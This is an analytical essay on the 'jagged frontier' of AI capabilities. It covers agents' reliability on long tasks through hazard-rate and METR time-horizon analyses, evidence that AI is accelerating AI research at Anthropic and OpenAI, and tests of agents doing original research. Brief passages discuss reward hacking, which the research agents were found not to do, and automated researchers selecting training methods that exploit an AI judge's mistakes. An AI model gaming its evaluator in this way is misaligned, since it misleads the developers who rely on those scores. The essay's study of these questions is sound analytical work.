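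The most revealing job was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list. Unlike the models that built the chess app, it checked its work, by having other agents criticize every word and compare the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors, even with the help of other advanced AIs. But the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them.

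Each problem took the AI minutes to fix once Mollick had pointed it out. He wonders whether these lapses came from a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to specify what he wanted. His instructions can't fully explain them, because he had asked for something fun and engaging from the start. These are a few trials by one user, who may have chosen the most interesting ones, but they fit the other evidence fairly well. The model was strong wherever it could compare its work with something definite, such as a source or a working keyboard, and weaker where the only test was whether a reader would enjoy it. A second AI can do much of the fact-checking, but in this case a person had to look at the website to notice that it was dull.

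### An experiment that would decide the question

Developers change many things between one model and the next, so researchers can't tell from rising scores how much of the improvement carried over from checkable tasks. A better experiment would take several copies of one model and give each a different amount of extra training, only on mathematics and code. The copies and human professionals would then attempt the same open-ended tasks, written after the training so that no copy could have practiced on them. Judges would compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Some tasks, such as running a business with actual customers, should last long enough to have real outcomes, because a judge who sees only the plan may reward one that merely reads well.

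If open-ended scores rose steadily with extra training, developers could rely on the method they know best, and the uneven phase would probably be short. If the scores stayed flat while mathematics improved, each kind of work would need its own source of training, and the phase would last until developers had found enough of them. The scores might also rise at first and then level off, which could happen if models learned general habits early, such as checking their work, and mostly mathematical tricks after that. If a jagged-capability world arose without anyone choosing it, the scores would probably follow this last pattern, with proofs continuing to improve while judgment improved little further.

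## Whether agents become reliable on long tasks

Even an agent with good judgment may fail at long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent will finish the task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A manager who watched only ten steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. To finish the whole task correctly 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, making a hundredth as many mistakes.

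If long tasks work like this, agents could seem nearly perfect at short ones for years before anyone can trust them to do a big project unsupervised. How many years depends on how fast they improve and on whether they can correct their own mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids having to count steps. He assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance of failing the hazard rate. The minutes are those a person would need for the work, since the agent may be much faster. Success then declines with length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

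S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where t is the length of the task in human working time and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a day's work half the time doesn't make it able to do two days' work half the time.

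The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task if the 50% horizon is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 24 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 7.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2 minutes |

Someone who needs this agent to succeed 99% of the time can give it only 21 minutes of work before checking the result. That is much less of a job than the 24-hour figure, equal to three working days, suggests it could take over.

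Ord compared the formula with METR's measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so by the formula its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error but called for a proper statistical test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later tried an exponential curve like his on mathematical programming problems, and the curve ranked AI models much as METR's did. The paper warns that such horizons summarize results on one benchmark and don't explain why models fail.

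### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula underestimates an agent's chance of finishing if the agent can undo its mistakes. In the 100-step example, an agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes leaves one unrepaired on only 0.1% of steps, and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it finishes 99% of the time, even though it still makes mistakes at the same rate.

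METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Ord thought the good fit of his formula suggested that agents were still not very good at recovering from mistakes. Both could be right, since agents may have improved at recovering but still been poor at it.

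An agent can only fix mistakes it notices. They are often easy to notice in programming because the code crashes or a test fails. An agent writing a market report gets no error message when it misunderstands the client on the first page, and it may base the next forty pages on that misunderstanding. Compounding errors are therefore probably a bigger problem in open-ended work than in the tasks METR uses to measure them.

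A checker also lets users make up for an unreliable agent by running it again. If an agent solves a problem half the time, and its failures are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of seven attempts will succeed. The checker can pick out that attempt, so the user hardly needs a reliable agent. Someone who asks for seven business strategies has no such checker and has to read all seven.

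People's success rates seem to fall less than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people completed tasks of an hour and a half about half the time. Ord's formula predicts that they would complete 12-hour tasks only about 0.4% of the time, but they completed them more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the formula's value for six hours, so the gap is larger than he reported.) Perhaps people are better at repairing mistakes. But the data also mixed people of different abilities, and the strongest would account for most of the successes at 12 hours.

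In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had added one parameter to his formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

With k equal to 1, this is the original formula. With k below 1, the hazard rate falls during the task, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but a shorter horizon at high reliability, because more of the failures come early. If k is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours has a 99% horizon of only about 75 seconds.

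Ord considers 99% horizons, which much useful work depends on, deeply uncertain. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than this one, and it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The two curves nearly agree in the middle, where most of the data are, and differ at the extremes.

The falling hazard rate may not be real either. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight. Among eight-hour tasks, it will complete half of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Its success rate over all the tasks will fall more and more slowly with length, as though its hazard rate fell during each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out this explanation, or even a hazard rate that rises during each task.

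Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes as an agent works. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. A falling rate makes the two short successes less likely, because the agent has to get through the riskiest part twice, while a rising rate makes the long success less likely. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favored a falling hazard rate. For the five frontier models in an older version of the data, the evidence pointed to a rising one.

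In the newer version, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The older result could also arise if human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. So nobody yet knows whether a typical agent becomes safer or more dangerous to leave unsupervised as a job goes on.

### METR's time horizons

METR calculates a time horizon by comparing agents with people. It has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get valid times this way, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores them. For each agent, METR fits the curve

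ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the agent's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls with length. The right-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the 80% horizon too, but nothing close to 99%.

The 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures are only roughly comparable because METR changed some of its tasks between measurements. By that February, the tasks were almost too easy to distinguish the best models, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time on the original chart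 as four months, down from the seven months METR first measured.

This trend gives an estimate of how long the agent in the example would take to become trustworthy. Its 99% horizon has to grow about 69-fold, from 21 minutes to 24 hours, which is 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months. If k is 0.6, the 99% horizon starts at 75 seconds, and the agent needs 10.2 doublings, or about three years. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, those 10.2 doublings would take just under six years.

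These calculations assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. In METR's early data, the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 and 212 days, but nobody has checked whether the 99% horizon does too. If the assumption holds, compounding errors alone won't keep agents unreliable for decades on the kind of work METR tests.

### Doubts about the trend

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether a tenfold increase in horizon always represents the same amount of progress. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes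 were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart. Their criticism matters more for the future, because the tasks they studied stop at about 30 hours. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons could jump with little real improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere past a day, horizons could stop growing even as models keep improving.

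The human times are uncertain too. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if METR's times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is only about five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

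A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a task's length may have little to do with what makes it hard for AI, and a longer time horizon in software doesn't guarantee better performance.

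### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks are tidier than the work people bring to an agent. The figures Naam set against the *AI 2027* scenario come from real tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to agents. He compared them with time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By this estimate, the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes for agents inside the companies.

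The ratios are smaller, at 33 and 41, when Naam compares the companies' figures with estimates for the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Like Karpathy, he blames the benchmarks' reliance on checkable tasks.

An addendum to his article considers three objections. One is that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure. The conversion adds error, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to explain the gap by itself. Another is that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies. That could be true, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, but a lead can't explain why a given model does so much worse at work than on benchmarks.

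The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. People have completed most of METR's tasks, but an employee may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or that nobody could do with the information in the request. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. By Ord's formula, this makes its 80% horizon almost four times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is 18 times shorter, and at 20% the agent has no 80% horizon, however good it is.

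OpenAI's own numbers suggest that many agent failures have little to do with a task's length. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If mistakes simply compounded, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete less than 4% of three-hour tasks. The 46% estimate and the 12-minute horizon would be consistent if agents failed at about 17% of tasks regardless of length, and had a half-life of about three and a half hours on the rest. This is a rough calculation from two estimates, and other explanations are possible.

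Those failures still matter to a company. Some requests may be impossible for anyone, but others may only require asking the right colleague, like the Georgetown finance work Toner described. A person would ask and then finish the job. Making an agent more accurate at each step wouldn't help with such tasks, so the gap Naam found could remain even after the problem of compounding errors is solved.

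Agents inside OpenAI are nonetheless improving. Their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to twice that in October. By Ord's formula, that roughly equates to the 50% horizon doubling in seven or eight months, about half as fast as METR's recent trend. This estimate may understate the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as agents get better.

### How far reliability has followed capability

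A success rate doesn't show what an agent's failures are like. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy, tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The four dimensions of reliability they measured didn't all improve together. Robustness was already high, apart from the trouble with reworded requests. Safety clearly improved. In customer service, the newest models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a caller's identity before changing a booking, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

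Predictability improved only in part. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their confidence ratings are closer to how often they are right. But an agent that is right 80% of the time could be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence on everything, which wouldn't tell a manager which results to check. The ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones mostly improved on customer service tasks. On general assistance tasks it didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

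Agents were most disappointing in their consistency. They often failed when they retried a task they could solve. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem.

Some of this lag is unavoidable because the researchers' consistency score is lowest when an agent succeeds half the time. If an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. Flat consistency could therefore mean that agents are halfway through learning many tasks. The score will approach 1 if they eventually succeed almost every time, so today's lag is weak evidence that the lag will be permanent.

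Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer service benchmark, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every agent, and predictability and safety for almost every agent. It didn't reliably improve consistency, so the inconsistency seems to come from the agents.

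METR's repeated runs make agents look somewhat more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result. This happened in 83% of cases, whereas the expected rate would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and only the task's length mattered. Zhao cites another analysis in which the 50% horizon became about 2.3 times shorter when an agent had to succeed in all four of four runs. It would have been four times shorter if the hazard rate were constant and the same for every task.

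On software tasks, an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread randomly. A manager can plan around these failures if the same tasks recur, but not if every task is new. Rerunning the agent is also less useful, because repeated attempts won't help with a task it fails every time.

### Measuring reliability directly

Most of these uncertainties exist because researchers infer how agents behave on long, important jobs from how often they complete shorter ones. Measuring a 99% success rate directly takes a lot of work. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 different tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so a convincing test needs at least 300 tasks. If each task took a person 24 hours, timing one person on each would take 7,200 hours of skilled work, or more than three years of full-time work for one employee.

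Cheaper experiments could answer much of the question. As Zhao proposes, researchers could give agents the same task at several lengths, such as reports on 5, 20 and 80 companies, and run each version many times to see how the risk of failure changes during a job. They could also plant an early mistake in an agent's work, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, and record how often the agent finds it before the end. OpenAI or Google could give a random sample of staff requests to both agents and employees, with the same information and the same chance to ask questions. That would help show how many of the requests were really impossible.

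If newer agents found most of the planted mistakes and their success rate hardly fell as tasks got longer, compounding errors would soon stop being a reason to supervise them. If agents kept building on the mistakes even as their accuracy at each step improved, people would have to keep checking long jobs partway through. And if employees could do most of the short tasks that agents fail, longer time horizons alone wouldn't make agents trustworthy. Developers would have to find out what the employees knew, or whom they asked, and give agents access to the same information or people.

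## Whether AI can do the research that removes its own weaknesses

Developers might not have to find such fixes themselves. Since AI research consists largely of coding and measurement, a developer can use its models to work on their own weaknesses, and each improvement makes the next round of research faster. If this works, AI's uneven capabilities would be temporary, because its strengths in coding and measurement would help remove its weaknesses elsewhere.

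Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also expected that AI able to pass the engineering benchmarks of the time would speed up research significantly. In May 2026, *Automating AI Research*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, argued that AI had already automated a major part of researchers' work, since they increasingly let it write the tests and check the code too.

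The later steps are less certain because the parts of research that AI does badly may delay the rest, and faster research may improve only measurable abilities.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work in a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

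| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit on how much AI can speed up research rises as the share of work it doesn't help with shrinks. Starting from the first row, extending AI's help to half of that slow work speeds up research more than making AI ten times faster at what it already does. If the slow work is waiting for computers, spending more on them can shorten it. If it is deciding what to investigate, AI has to get better at judgment before research can go much faster, and poor judgment is one of the weaknesses that faster research was supposed to remove.

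The amount of code written is a bad measure of the speed-up. In a LessWrong post about Anthropic's researchers, Kwa, who works at METR, considers the case where all work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of the researchers' time, making coding instant could at most double their output, provided they wrote no code that went to waste. They could still write far more than twice as much code by trying ideas they would previously have skipped.

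### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

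Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

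METR's subjective guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025. One employee said the biggest of these was probably hiring. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

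Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for estimating how much of the work stays slow. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself).

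The public may also hear about acceleration late. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, according to FutureSearch.

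### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on both training computation and algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate of the increase in labor needed to roughly tenfold. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

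By the bottleneck formula, researchers can work ten times faster only if less than a tenth of their work stays slow. That small a share is surprising if research depends heavily on judgment and AI has little of it. One possible explanation is that quick experiments partly replace judgment, since someone who can test 20 ideas in an afternoon doesn't need to be good at guessing which will work. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

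The labor estimate may also be too high. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers got faster would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out. In the model he uses,

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor, including AI's, and C is computing power for experiments. With C fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If C doubles as well, it takes only twice as much. Tadepalli calculates that, with this extra computing power included, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

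Both explanations raise the same problem for the self-undermining argument. If researchers make up for poor judgment by running more experiments, their progress depends on how many chips the company can get, and AI can't produce chips by writing code.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026). Success rates varied even more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

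So agents' strengths and weaknesses don't simply divide between code and judgment, since writing serving code is a coding task. It may be hard for agents because the code has to run very fast and fit into a large existing system, while monitoring mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong. But a program can measure the code's speed and correctness, so developers can probably make agents better at writing it with the training methods they already have.

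*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, describes how OpenAI made an earlier set of estimates. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

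If OpenAI made the November estimates in the same way, they leave out much of the open-ended work, where it is often unclear whether an agent has succeeded. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they are unlikely to keep delegating tasks that agents do badly. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had also needed at least one human intervention.

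The September report also used a taxonomy of more than sixty tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to sort agents' work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Agents were especially good at fixing broken research infrastructure. Several teams noticed fewer colleagues coming to their office hours for help with experiments, and one stopped holding them.

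### Tests of original research

Agents have already done some kinds of AI research better than people when a program can score the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimizing models of about GPT-2's level and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

These results support the self-undermining argument, but only for work that already has a clear measure. People had chosen what the agents should improve, and a program scored the attempts. An agent can't learn from a fixed score which hypotheses are worth testing, or when to give up on an approach and start over.

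In their own study, Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Toner, chose research with no such measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

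The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the original authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

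The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents honestly reported that their promising ideas had failed.

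Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole model budget in about two days. Newer models may do better, and the study left out Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The failures are still informative because they happened after the engineering had succeeded, so faster coding wouldn't have fixed either paper.

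### Improving what nobody can score

Automated researchers need a way to tell whether a change has made a model better. They have thousands of tests for programming, but they must rely on human judgment, such as Mollick's, for the lapses of taste he found in Fable 5.2. In its study of AI progress, Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify than in mathematics and programming. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is also about well-specified tasks.

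More research could even be harmful if the measure of success is poor. Suppose automated researchers try a thousand training methods and keep the one whose models score best with an AI judge. They may well pick the method whose models benefit most from the judge's mistakes. Trying ten thousand methods would make this more likely, even though the winning score would be higher.

Many experiments in AI research give results within days, which is an advantage over business strategy. A developer could let a model choose experiments, run them, and reward the choices that led to good results. This would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively. At $3,000 per attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost $30 million, and a million would cost $3 billion. Finding enough expert graders would be much harder. If each paper took an expert two days to grade, 10,000 papers would take one person more than 80 years.

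A reliable AI reviewer would remove that limit. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that their AI reviewers might be better at recognizing good research than the agents were at producing it, in which case developers could use such reviewers to train better agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The reviewers were also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, and they listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones.

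Even excellent judgment about experiments might not help an agent deal with suppliers or plan a summer of camps. To end the jagged-capability world, automated researchers would probably have to find something that helps with all kinds of work, such as the more efficient way of learning that Aschenbrenner thought must exist. Learning efficiency is easier to measure than research taste. Researchers could invent new checkable tasks and count how many examples a model needs to learn each one. If a new method cut that number from thousands to ten, it might also help an agent learn the habits of an unfamiliar office, though researchers would have to test it there. This seems the most plausible way for research on checkable measures to fix weaknesses that nobody can score.

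### What would decide the question

If the self-undermining argument is right, AI can improve AI at work it currently does badly. Researchers could test this by giving a group of agents a model, a large computing budget, and the job of making the model better at some open-ended work, such as planning and running small businesses. A team of human researchers would get the same model, budget, and job. After several months, the original model and both teams' versions would attempt new tasks, and judges would compare the results without knowing which model had produced them. If the agents' version improved about as much as the human team's, unevenness would probably not last long. If it improved only on scores that the agents had devised, faster research wouldn't be enough to remove the unevenness.

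Other tests would give answers sooner. Researchers could repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with current models, mix the AI papers with human ones on the same questions, and ask experts who hadn't worked on those questions to grade them all blind. If AI reviewers given the same papers ranked them much as the experts did, developers would have a usable measure of research judgment.

AI companies could also publish how their researchers divide their time among the six phases of research. As AI takes over building and running experiments, people should spend a larger share of their time deciding what to do, just as the slow part of the 100-day project grew from 20% of the time to 71%. If that share rises and stays high, human judgment is the bottleneck, and the acceleration should level off unless running many experiments can replace more of that judgment. If people start spending less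 time on decisions too, and the models keep improving just as fast, AI is probably taking over the judgment as well.

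## Whether the gap could last for decades

Even if AI turns out to be poor at research judgment, people will keep looking for ways to make agents reliable, so a gap between AI's best skills and its reliability as an agent would have to persist through decades of well-funded work. If METR's trend continues, agents will take between 22 months and six years to go from completing 24-hour software tasks half the time to completing them 99% of the time. For the gap to last 20 years, either progress would have to become roughly three to eleven times slower, or the gap would have to lie in work that the trend doesn't describe.

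How long the gap lasts also depends on whether it is a delay or an equilibrium, though the two can look the same for years. A delay ends once developers have done enough work, even if that takes 20 years. In an equilibrium, something offsets their progress as fast as they make it, so extra work doesn't close the gap any sooner.

### A slower trend in ordinary work

METR's trend comes mostly from software. The broadest evidence about other office work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study that MIT's FutureTech lab published in April and expanded in July. The researchers wanted to know how AI gains new abilities. In a "crashing wave", it goes quickly from failing at a small group of tasks to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", it gradually improves at almost everything.

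The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 tasks in American jobs and kept the 11,768 on which they estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short, realistic assignments that included all the necessary information. The researchers then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits. The July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, up from about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings in April.

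AI seems to be improving gradually across a wide range of tasks. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Task length made surprisingly little difference. By the study's estimate, a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. With the steeper slope that the researchers calculated from METR's data, it would succeed at only 34% of the ten-hour tasks. Success rates didn't vary much by occupation either, ranging from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the written parts of installation and repair work.

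Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time, and that by 2035 they could almost always meet the standard of an average worker. In their model, the odds of success grow by roughly half each year. A success rate of 70% in late 2025 would therefore rise to 99% in about 2035 and 99.9% in about 2040. So even a trend much slower than METR's would close the gap within about 15 years, at least on work like this.

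But the models answered once, from a complete description, and never had to open a file or ask a colleague a question. Most jobs contain a lot of work that isn't like this, so models could improve steadily on such assignments and still be very bad at running a department.

### Slower growth in computing power

Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound, because they doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has. If developers' computing power kept tripling every year, it would be 59,000 times greater in ten years, which nobody could afford without enormous improvements in chips. They also cite signs that progress on algorithms may be slowing.

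Suppose growth in computing power falls from threefold to 30% a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost nine years instead of two. If improvements in agents' reliability slowed in proportion, the 22 months would become nearly eight years, and the six years would become about 25. A shortage of computing power could keep agents unreliable for decades, but only if the pessimistic estimate is right and better algorithms don't make up for the shortage. AI that speeds up AI research would make this less likely.

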